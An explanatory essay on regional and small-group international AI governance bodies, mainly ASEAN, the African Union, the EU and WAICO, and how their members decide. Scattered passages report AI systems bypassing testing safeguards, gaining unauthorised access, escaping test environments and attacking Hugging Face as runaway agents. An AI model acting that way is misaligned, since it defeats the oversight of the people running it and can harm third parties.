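# Regional and small-group international bodies for AI governance, and how their members reach agreement

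## Types of international AI bodies and the ways they decide

International bodies for AI governance are the organisations, networks and looser groups in which states agree on common rules, or at least common positions, on artificial intelligence. Some, such as the European Union and the African Union, existed long before AI became a diplomatic subject and deal with it alongside many other issues. Others are less than two years old and deal almost entirely with AI. Only a few can create legal duties. The rest produce declarations, and much of the debate about these bodies is over how much those declarations matter.

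### Why frontier AI is an international matter

Most of the recent activity concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Older systems each did a single job, but one frontier model can write software, answer questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer. This breadth also creates risks. For example, a thief could use the same model to find a software flaw that the program's owner would use to find and repair it.

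Diplomats repeatedly raise three dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot readily stop it. All three appear in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy of a text that nine states and nine companies signed on 9 November. Each danger crosses borders in a different way. An attack over the internet can start in any country, and the software it exploits is much the same across countries. A pathogen made with a model's help would spread with travellers, including to countries where nobody could use the model. A system that has escaped its operators' control may already be running on other people's computers, which could be in any country.

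Some of this has already happened on a small scale. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement of 21 September, the leaders of 20 states and the president of the European Commission wrote that AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek report on the call, links this passage to an attack by runaway AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is less clear what such incidents prove. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, around 400 scientists asked in October for an international body to oversee containment and incident reporting, but Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, did not sign and has argued that the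 incidents mainly reflect engineering failures.

AI developers are mostly in two countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. A Wall Street Journal account, summarised in Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, says the states pressing hardest for global safeguards are mainly users of AI and not hosts of its leading companies. Britain, for example, depends on Washington's permission to test American models early. The Trump administration temporarily stopped American laboratories from giving the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, early access to their models. CNA reports that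 the administration lifted the block in October.

### Regional, minilateral and universal bodies

A regional organisation is a standing body of states from one part of the world. Examples include the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union, the European Union and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Members also deal with each other on many other subjects, so a government that concedes on AI can hope for something in return on trade or migration.

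A minilateral body is a small group of states, chosen for their interests or capabilities, that cooperates on one problem outside the organisations open to all states. The clearest case is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, fits the definition more loosely because its leaders discuss a wide range of problems.

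A universal body, such as the United Nations, is open to every state, though not every state necessarily joins. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Any state may join. So far 38 have signed as founders. Sytnik notes in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the Russian daily Kommersant, that none of them belongs to the G7 or the EU.

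Political scientists draw these lines slightly differently. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) starts from a classic definition of multilateralism as coordination among three or more states under general principles of conduct. Under this definition, a group of five could qualify. He also cites a narrower account that describes multilateral dialogue as inclusive and institutionalised, and distinguishes it from minilateralism and coalitions of the willing. The narrower account is closer to how diplomats use the term.

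Governments use more than one form of cooperation. Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica and signed the WAICO agreement, and its president has signed the September call. According to InfoCom, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched that call with Finland's president, told reporters that the UN has a broad scope and that the G7 and the larger G20 could serve as more focused forums. Companies have also begun to sign texts alongside governments, as they did in Paris. Natorski thinks this changes less than it seems to, because states still decide the agenda, negotiate the wording and control what follows. His argument is only partly convincing for the Paris text, which includes several promises that only a developer can keep.

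### Four ways of deciding

Under **consensus**, a decision passes without a vote if no member formally objects, even if some would have preferred something else. Under **unanimity**, every member has to say yes, as when all twelve jurors in a criminal trial must agree on the verdict. The two words are often used as synonyms, but a state that has doubts and wants to avoid a dispute can let a proposal pass under consensus by staying silent, while its silence would block the proposal under strict unanimity. Either rule gives each member a veto, but under consensus a member has to object openly to use it.

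A **qualified majority** is a required share of the members above half, sometimes combined with a required share of the population. The result binds members who voted against it. In the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote, most laws need the support of at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population.

An **opt-in declaration** is a text that its organisers write and others may choose to sign. It represents only its signatories, and those who join later accept the existing wording. Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, on protecting AI technology and infrastructure, began with ten signatories, all participants in the initiative (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission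 to sign the following week (Anews, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026).

Opting in lets the most willing states write as strict a text as they like, but other states can stay out. Britain, France, the United States and China were all absent when the September call appeared. Britain and France signed in Paris seven weeks later, but the United States and China, which have most of the computing power, did not.

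Some bodies seek consensus first and vote only if that fails. WAICO's council is to work this way, with one vote for each state and a two-thirds majority needed to decide. If all 38 WAICO founders took their seats and voted, 26 votes would be enough. The African Union's assembly of leaders has a similar fallback. A fallback can matter even if nobody ever uses it, because a government that refuses every compromise knows the others can go ahead without it.

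### Agreeing a text, ratifying it, carrying it out

A headline saying that states have "agreed" on AI may mean that they have adopted or signed a text, ratified it, or carried it out. Negotiators first agree a text, which leaders or ministers then adopt or sign. A declaration needs no further legal step. For a treaty, signature is mostly a statement of intent, and the state becomes bound when it ratifies. To ratify, its parliament or government gives the approval domestic law requires and then notifies the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's official record. Treaties commonly need a minimum number of ratifications before they take effect for any state. Most of the spending comes in the last stage, carrying out the text, which requires staff, laboratories, inspectors, and companies that change what they do.

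WAICO shows how easily signature, ratification and entry into force can be confused. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and 38 had signed by 12 August. China became the first to ratify only in November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Russia, which had also signed in July, accepted the agreement by government decree that same month, but Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reports that its foreign ministry had yet to notify China, the depositary. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date both the agreement and the decree take effect, although these are separate events. The decree establishes only Russia's consent, so it leaves open whether the organisation legally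 exists yet.

An EU regulation applies in every member state once the Union adopts it, without national ratification, but its implementation can lag. The AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on AI, requires each state to name a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test AI products, and a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale. The Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* found that only three member states had designated both. Tanner and colleagues record that in 2026 the Union postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

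A declaration can in principle produce results faster than a law if its signatories control what they promise. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in Paris and can build the shutdown mechanisms they promised without waiting for a parliament. Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that nobody has yet explained how the commitments will be enforced. Even a simple arrangement between two governments can stall. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but VOA reports that it was still not operating in mid-November.

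### The main bodies in December 2026

| Body | Members | Decision rule | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | The 11 ASEAN states | Consensus | None; political cooperation |
| African Union | 55 African states | Consensus, failing that two thirds | Its AI strategy is guidance |
| European Union | 27 European states | Qualified majority for most laws, with the European Parliament | Binding law |
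| Council of Europe | 46 European states; its AI treaty is also open to others | Two thirds to adopt a treaty; each state then chooses whether to join | Binding on states that ratify |
| G7 | Seven states, with the EU taking part | Consensus | None; political declarations |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories in June 2026 | Opt-in signature | None |
| International network of AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the EU | Voluntary joint work | None; technical cooperation |
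| September 2026 call | 20 states and the European Commission president at launch; nine more states since | Opt-in signature | None |
| November 2026 Paris declaration | Nine states and nine companies | Opt-in signature | None; political commitments |
| WAICO | 38 founding signatories | Consensus, failing that two thirds | Treaty, with ratification under way |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 193 states | Discussion, which the co-chairs summarise | None |

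Some of these counts will change. The figure for Pax Silica comes from Tanner and colleagues, and the nine later signatories of the September call come from The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. For Paris, BetaKit lists six governments and ten companies, but the Dutch government's list is more reliable because the Netherlands is a signatory. The entry beside the September call is "none" because the call creates no agency or testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* stresses. It leaves governments to negotiate the capability thresholds it mentions.

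These bodies are hard to compare because they have different purposes. Pax Silica exists mainly to protect supply chains. WAICO confines itself to civilian AI and gives much of its attention to spreading the technology. The network of institutes works on how to test models. Natorski cites an earlier survey of 47 proposals for international AI institutions, whose purposes included scientific assessment, emergency response, joint research and sharing benefits. A body may be quick or strict about something other than safety, and that record is only indirect evidence of how it would handle frontier risks.

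### Five views and four questions

Five camps disagree about which form of body suits frontier AI. Supporters of regional consensus, as practised by ASEAN and the African Union, argue that governments follow rules they were free to refuse. Supporters of binding regional law, who look to the European Union and the Council of Europe, argue that developers respond to enforceable duties. Those who favour a small group around the United States would start with the countries that have the chips and the models. Advocates of a coalition of middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight that are not superpowers, doubt that the United States or China will restrain itself and want the other countries to pool their markets and expertise. Supporters of open membership, whether in the United Nations or in WAICO, argue that a technology that reaches everyone needs rules that everyone has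 had the chance to consent to. The camps disagree about whether requiring everyone's agreement weakens what is agreed, whether a shared threat brings states together, including rivals, and whether these bodies can act in time when new models appear every few months. They also disagree about whether members can inspect AI developers, most of them on American or Chinese soil, without losing sovereignty. There is evidence on each of these four questions.

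## The case for regional consensus: ASEAN and the African Union

Supporters of regional consensus argue that it suits organisations whose members have little in common. ASEAN's eleven members include an absolute monarchy (Brunei), two one-party communist states (Vietnam and Laos), a country in civil war (Myanmar) and several electoral democracies. Income per person in Singapore is more than fifty times that in Myanmar. Laos might be unable to meet a testing requirement that Singapore could meet with its existing staff. Supporters argue that governments this different will join a common project only if the other members can neither outvote them nor pass judgement on them. In their view, voluntary rules keep every member taking part, and a government has less reason to resist a rule it was free to refuse.

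The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the argument to AI, saying that voluntary commitments suit states with little in common politically or economically and give poorer members time to catch up before regulation burdens them. It concedes that, because members are free to choose their own approaches, a company working in both Singapore and Malaysia has to deal with two. Singapore has built AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems, while Malaysia has set up a national AI office. Brookings' *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way* is more positive about this variety and presents the region's attention to local conditions, including its work on multilingual language models, as a lesson for other countries outside the rich world.

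### The ASEAN Way

The best-known account of this style of diplomacy, political scientist Amitav Acharya's *Constructing a Security Community in Southeast Asia* (2001), traces what diplomats call the "ASEAN Way" to the organisation's early years. When five states founded ASEAN in 1967, Indonesia had just ended an armed campaign against Malaysia, Singapore had left the Malaysian federation two years earlier, and the Philippines claimed the Malaysian state of Sabah. Each government had reason to fear that a neighbour would back its rebels. To address that fear, members adopted the norm of non-interference, under which states do not intervene in one another's internal affairs. They wrote it into a treaty in 1976 and into the ASEAN Charter in 2007.

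Ministers have developed working habits around the norm. They talk privately before they negotiate, avoid criticising one another in public and put off disputes they cannot settle. Indonesian officials borrowed two words from village politics to describe the method, *musyawarah* (consultation) and *mufakat* (consensus). Acharya sees these habits as more than a polite cover for weakness because they gave governments that distrusted one another a reason to keep meeting.

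In a later article, *How Ideas Spread* (2004), Acharya compared two ideas with foreign roots. ASEAN accepted "cooperative security", regular security talks that include rivals, because it resembled what members already did, and in 1994 they built a regional forum around it. In 1998 Thailand proposed "flexible engagement", under which members could openly discuss a neighbour's domestic policies when those policies had effects across the border. Most other members rejected it. Acharya was not writing about AI, but his comparison suggests that ASEAN governments would be willing to share testing methods and training courses but would resist any body that reports publicly on a member's failings, even when those failings harm its neighbours.

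### How ASEAN reaches a decision

Article 20 of the ASEAN Charter makes consultation and consensus the basic principle of decision-making. Most of the work takes place well before ministers meet. A member, often the one in the chair, proposes a text. Officials from each capital review it in a working group and then in a meeting of senior officials, where a government can object without embarrassing anyone. Drafters soften, postpone or drop the passages that draw objections. Ministers then adopt what remains, or leaders do if the text is important.

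ASEAN's chair normally rotates each year among its members in alphabetical order. The member in the chair sets the year's priorities, sounds out reluctant governments and judges when silence amounts to consent. It can also obstruct agreement. In 2012, when Cambodia was chair, the foreign ministers ended their annual meeting without a joint communiqué for the first time in 45 years, because Cambodia would not accept the language on the South China Sea that the Philippines and Vietnam wanted.

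If consensus fails, Article 20 allows the leaders to decide how to settle the matter. But the leaders also work by consensus, so a determined government can block agreement there too.

Article 21 of the ASEAN Charter allows some flexibility. Under the "ASEAN Minus X" formula, members that are ready carry out an economic commitment first and the others join later. Every member must agree to use the formula, so some members cannot go ahead if another objects. The formula also applies only to carrying out economic commitments. It could cover a rule on AI in cross-border trade, but probably not a rule on dangerous capabilities if members treated it as a security matter.

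### From a voluntary guide to a safety network

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed their first common text on AI, the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, in Singapore in February 2024. The guide offers voluntary principles to organisations that develop or use AI. In its bulletin for business, ASEAN (2024) described this approach as market-driven and noted that most members had also chosen soft regulation at home. One of the principles is human-centricity, which Trajano (2025), in a brief for the National Bureau of Asian Research, explains as designing AI to promote well-being and protect people, especially the vulnerable, from harm or exploitation. In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn (2026), called the guide a "baseline standard" for the region and listed two additions from 2025: an expanded guide on generative AI and a roadmap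 with practical tools for governments. ASEAN does not require companies to follow any of the three texts.

The ASEAN AI Safety Network was a more ambitious project, and it went through the usual consultation. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, made it one of its economic priorities for the year. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a Malaysian government account, dates the project's endorsement to January 2025 and describes a feasibility study and consultations with the other members. ASEAN's leaders met in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October and adopted a declaration creating the network. It opens by expressing a shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI while mitigating its risks (ASEAN, 2025).

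CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* (2025), a summary for civil-society groups, describes a voluntary, non-binding network that will share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop national and regional safeguards. Universities, companies and civil-society groups can take part. ASEAN's leaders promised that the network would respect national sovereignty, and left its operating rules and a "sustainable funding model" for the digital ministers to work out. On these terms, its staff could not require a developer to hand over a model or a government to explain its decisions. They could help a Cambodian official learn how testers in Singapore examine a chatbot, which would be useful if Cambodia lacks that expertise.

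Progress since then has been slow. US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) anticipated a headquarters in Malaysia by early 2026, with its own secretariat and a governing council of senior officials. In January the digital ministers endorsed the leaders' declaration, and Malaysia's digital minister confirmed that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). At the same meeting the ministers adopted ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), which puts an existing working group of officials in the lead and describes the network as a supporting mechanism. In July Kao said in Shanghai that the network "will be formally established within this year". The network appears not to have launched by early December, more than 13 months after the leaders' declaration.

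The change of chair may be part of the reason. The Philippines took over for 2026 and chose a different AI project, a declaration on helping small firms use the technology, which Kao expected the leaders to adopt in November. After their May summit, the leaders said they looked forward to that declaration and reaffirmed respect for sovereignty, with dialogue and consultation as the main way to handle differences (ASEAN, 2026). Supporters can fairly point out that no member has left the network, though membership has so far required almost nothing of them.

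Some of the voluntary work is more concrete. Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework* (2026) describes a November meeting where the region's banking associations moved ahead with a common baseline for AI governance. They want to reduce the differences between national rules that make it harder for banks to use AI across borders. They will next write a roadmap that sets out tasks, their order and who is responsible, and align it with the officials' working group. They will also hold workshops for sharing information on digital fraud twice a year instead of once. These steps are small, but banks have commercial reasons to take them without waiting for a treaty.

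ASEAN has also looked for technical help outside the region. At a summit in Manila on 17 November 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, highlighted the launch of a Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership, according to Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026). Few details are public. 72news's *Япония и страны АСЕАН осудили политику экономического принуждения* (2026), a Russian report based on the Japanese news agency Kyodo, describes the partnership as an exchange of information and good practice.

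The partnership builds on earlier agreements. In October 2025 Japan proposed an AI "co-creation" initiative, whose aims include help with national strategies and legislation, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In a joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Japanese and ASEAN digital ministers then agreed to match ASEAN's two guides against Japan's AI guidelines for business and a voluntary code for advanced AI that the G7 adopted in 2023. A company that follows one set could then see how much of the other it already meets. The ministers also promised to cooperate with the AI Safety Network. Japan has had an AI safety institute since 2024, so the partnership could bring in expertise that most ASEAN governments lack.

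### A binding digital agreement and an unfinished maritime code

Consensus can also produce binding agreements. On 14 November 2026, three days before the summit with Japan, ASEAN ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement. The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026) calls it the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. Negotiations ran from September 2023 to May 2026, according to CNA's *ASEAN set to sign landmark regional digital economy framework agreement* (2026). The agreement is due to take effect in mid-May 2027, 180 days after signature.

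ASEAN's digital economy pact appears to require little on AI beyond cooperation. In SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026), Philippine trade undersecretary Allan Gepty explains that AI agreements among ASEAN members typically come under economic and technical cooperation, which usually means training workers. Members would negotiate specific programmes only after the pact took effect. Officials have not mentioned any duty to test frontier models or any limit on what developers may build.

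The agreement's protection of source code, the human-readable instructions from which software is built, may matter more for AI safety. In other trade agreements, such clauses usually stop governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling in their market, with exceptions for regulators and courts. If ASEAN's version follows that pattern, the breadth of its exceptions will affect how closely a member can examine an AI developer's software.

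Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the talks took so long because negotiators had to reconcile ambition with a text that every member could accept, according to UA.News' *ASEAN signs first digital economy agreement*, which cites CNA. They allowed exceptions for privacy, commercial confidentiality and national security. They also let members that are ready start particular projects while others join later, as in ASEAN Minus X. Gan told The Straits Times and other reporters that ASEAN therefore did not have to move at the speed of its slowest member.

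The Philippines had also hoped to finish a code of conduct for the South China Sea, where China's claims overlap with those of several ASEAN members, but it ran out of time. According to The Business Times' *Manila's Asean year* (2026), negotiators had provisionally agreed on about 80 per cent of the draft's paragraphs, but had not settled whether the code would be legally binding, which waters it would cover or how it would be enforced. The Philippine foreign secretary, Maria Theresa Lazaro, thought another five or six months might have been enough. That seems optimistic, since the open points are the hardest and ASEAN and China first committed to working towards a code in 2002.

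The contrast is weaker evidence about consensus than it might seem, because China is a party to the maritime talks, and ASEAN's members could agree among themselves and still have no code. The subjects also differ. A member that starts digital payments late loses some trade and does little damage to its neighbours, but a maritime code that leaves out a claimant or the disputed waters fails at its main purpose. An exception for national security made the digital agreement easier to sign, but it would not work in a code for the South China Sea, where national security is the whole subject.

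Rules for AI in banking or online trade resemble the digital agreement, and members could adopt them at different speeds. Limits on frontier models are more like the maritime code, because a state that stays out could host the developer that worries the others. The two states with most of the developers are not members of ASEAN.

### The haze agreement and calls for binding AI rules

Critics of the ASEAN Way often cite ASEAN's record on air pollution. In dry years, fires on Indonesian peatland and plantations send smoke across Singapore and Malaysia. ASEAN's members signed a binding treaty on this haze in June 2002, and it took effect the following year after six of them had ratified it. Singapore recorded its worst air pollution up to that time in June 2013, and Indonesia, where most of the smoke starts, ratified the treaty only in September 2014. The treaty contains no penalties, and members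 have to settle disputes by consultation or negotiation. Critics argue that the central flaw of consensus is that it gives the state that most needs to change the most control over what the others can ask of it.

Supporters reply that a different voting rule would not have helped. A majority of ASEAN governments could not have made Indonesia's parliament ratify the treaty, and it had already been legally binding on the others for more than a decade without stopping the smoke. This is a good answer on the voting rule, but it gives less support to the broader claim that governments follow rules they were free to refuse. The haze returned on an enormous scale in 2015, a year after Indonesia freely accepted the treaty. Indonesia may have lacked the ability to control the fires more than the willingness, and voluntary consent does not provide that ability.

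By then, Singapore had stopped relying on the treaty alone. A 2014 law lets it prosecute companies, including foreign ones, for causing haze in Singapore. Countries that import AI could similarly place legal obligations on whoever sells a model in their market. ASEAN's voluntary texts do not prevent this, and Vietnam passed its own AI law in December 2025.

National laws can add to the patchwork, though, and some writers want ASEAN to legislate. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) argues that ASEAN needs binding regional rules because it has left a widening gap in governance and a fragmented set of national regulations. But Trajano points out that ASEAN's members keep full sovereignty and that, unlike the European Union, it has no parliament with legislative power. A binding AI agreement would therefore need the same kind of negotiation as the digital agreement. That took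 just over three years from the first talks to signature, even though every member expected to gain, and it still needed an exception for national security.

### Members in different coalitions

Keeping every member involved is worth less if members make their main AI commitments elsewhere. Indonesia, Laos, Brunei and Vietnam have signed the agreement founding China's new organisation, WAICO. Singapore signed the September call for control of frontier models and the American-led San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology. ASEAN's rules don't prevent either choice, and a small country that buys chips from one power and uses cheap open models from the other has good reasons to stay on good terms with both.

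ASEAN itself does much the same. In Shanghai, Kao spoke of closer coordination with China on standards and "safety norms", and the partnership with Japan followed four months later. Just before the Japan summit, Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, called for an independent AI policy for ASEAN countries, according to 72news.

Supporters see this as evidence of the value of consensus, because countries that signed competing texts still draft together in ASEAN. Their differing loyalties also make it hard for them to draft anything pointed. In January, ASEAN's digital ministers declared that they wanted a stronger "collective voice in global AI governance". A common position on, for example, inspecting American and Chinese laboratories would need the agreement of Singapore, Laos and Vietnam, and any of them could stop it by objecting. ASEAN can more easily agree on matters that do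 not require choosing between the great powers, such as training, shared test methods and fraud prevention.

### The African Union's version

The African Union can formally make decisions without every member's agreement. Under Article 7 of its founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, the assembly of leaders decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of member states, which is 37 of 55. Its rules on sovereignty are also less strict on paper. The Act forbids members to interfere in one another's internal affairs but gives the Union a right to intervene in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

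In practice, the African Union's leaders have been reluctant to act against a member. In January 2016, during a violent political crisis in Burundi, they declined to send a peacekeeping force without the government's consent, although the Union's Peace and Security Council had authorised one the month before. The two-thirds rule therefore probably matters less than it appears to.

The African Union has so far used guidance on AI. In July 2024 its ministers endorsed a *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* for 2025 to 2030. The strategy is mainly a development plan, with attention to agriculture, health and education. It encourages members to write national strategies, train specialists and build up data and computing power, and it also covers risks such as bias, disinformation and lost jobs. The argument from unequal capacity is strongest here, because many African governments have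 no agency that could enforce a detailed AI law, and imposing a duty they could not carry out would achieve little.

The African Union's earlier attempt at binding digital law supports that caution. Leaders adopted the Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity, electronic commerce and personal data, in June 2014. It needed ratification by 15 states, fewer than a third of the members, but took effect only in June 2023. The two-thirds rule did not speed up ratification, because it applies to decisions of the assembly and each state still ratifies for itself. Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya, four of the continent's largest economies, were not among the first 15 to ratify.

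Kenya passed a data-protection law in 2019 and Egypt in 2020, while the African Union's convention was still waiting for ratifications. The convention may have shaped these laws, since a treaty can influence governments that never ratify it. But both laws closely resemble the European Union's data-protection regulation, which already bound companies that handled Europeans' data, including companies based in Africa.

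## The case for binding regional law: the European Union and the Council of Europe

Supporters of binding regional law argue that a developer racing its competitors will delay a product or pay for more testing only if a regulator can punish it for refusing. A government that wants to shield a national company may accept such a regulator only because its neighbours can outvote it. Once a large market has enforceable rules, foreign companies must follow them to sell there, and may find it simpler to follow them everywhere. Supporters also hope that AI rules will spread abroad, as European data-protection law did to Kenya and Egypt.

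The European Union is the main test of this argument. It has about 450 million inhabitants, its laws override national ones, and its Court of Justice can fine a member government that ignores them. Roberto Viola of the European Commission made the case more gently at the UN's first dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. He said that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and that the Union's uniform rules intervene only where the risk is too high. The Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, published his speech as *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

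### How the Union passes a law

The Commission, the Union's executive, writes the proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the ministers in the Council each decide what they want to change and then negotiate a common text, mostly in closed meetings that the Commission also attends. Parliament and the Council must both approve the result.

The Council passes most laws by a qualified majority of 55 per cent of the states, or 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because only votes in favour count towards these thresholds. To block a law, opponents need at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the population, so three large countries cannot block one on their own.

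Ministers usually negotiate until nearly everyone agrees, so they are formally outvoted less often than the rule suggests. The chance of being outvoted still pushes holdouts to compromise, as it does with the fallback votes in WAICO and the African Union.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Its draft regulated AI mainly according to how people would use it. In June 2023 the Parliament asked for duties on the developers of the large models on which AI applications are built. France, Germany and Italy objected that November, when the negotiations were almost finished. In a joint paper they proposed that these developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France's promising young developer, Mistral, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had warned that strict rules would help their American rivals.

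France, Germany and Italy represented about 47 per cent of the Union's population, far more than a blocking minority needs, but they lacked the required fourth state. On 8 December negotiators agreed that all developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, and that the most powerful models would also need safety testing. France kept objecting into the new year. Germany dropped its resistance at the end of January, and France and Italy together represented only about 28 per cent of the population. On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 states approved the text. The Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46, and ministers gave final approval in May.

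Chatham House, a British think tank, concludes that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the requirements. That is partly right. The stricter duties start at a level of computing power that Mistral's models had probably not reached at the time, and companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. But the three governments had asked for a system without penalties, and the Act has large ones. Under a consensus rule, France could have held out alone for the text it wanted. Under the majority rule, France still used the considerable influence that large states have.

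### The Commission's powers and their first use

Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code of practice, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. Meta refused to sign the code, which is voluntary, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

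For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure is the limit, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Developers still don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, and those with models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

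The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules itself. National authorities handle most other AI systems, so the delays in appointing them matter much less for frontier models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* or 24 August according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that a request does not imply a finding of wrongdoing.

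On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments, including the attack on Hugging Face. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, and she wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

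Supporters can point out that American companies answered the first round of questions, which is more than ASEAN or the African Union could require of them. But companies must report such incidents to the Union immediately, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, and the regulator learned of some of them from a newspaper, so its reporting system does not yet work. Virkkunen said that information requests are the usual first step and that investigations may follow. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these powers by early December, so it is too early to know whether the threat of a fine changes how developers build and test their models.

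The Act also largely leaves out models that a company keeps for its own use, for example to speed up its research. Its duties apply to developers that place a model on the European market, and the testing duties cover work before release once a company plans to sell the model there. Several of the incidents that worried the Commission happened during testing, so this gap could matter a great deal.

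### The postponement of the rules for high-risk systems

The Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, decides who gets a loan or controls a medical device. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. Parliament and the Council agreed, and the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in late July 2026, days before the old deadline. The duties now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

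The Omnibus did not delay the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models, and it made the Act stricter in one respect by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

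So the delay is weak evidence about the Union's willingness to regulate frontier models. But it weakens the more general argument that binding law lets companies plan ahead, because a business that spent 2025 preparing for the original deadline now has a reason to wait next time.

### Foreign policy and national security

The EU treaties let ministers pass single-market laws by qualified majority. Most foreign policy decisions require unanimity, as do taxation and the admission of new members. In May 2022 Hungary held up an embargo on Russian oil for several weeks, until the other members exempted oil delivered by pipeline. Any member could likewise obstruct sanctions on a country that sheltered a reckless AI developer, but the Union could order the developer's model off the European market without unanimous consent.

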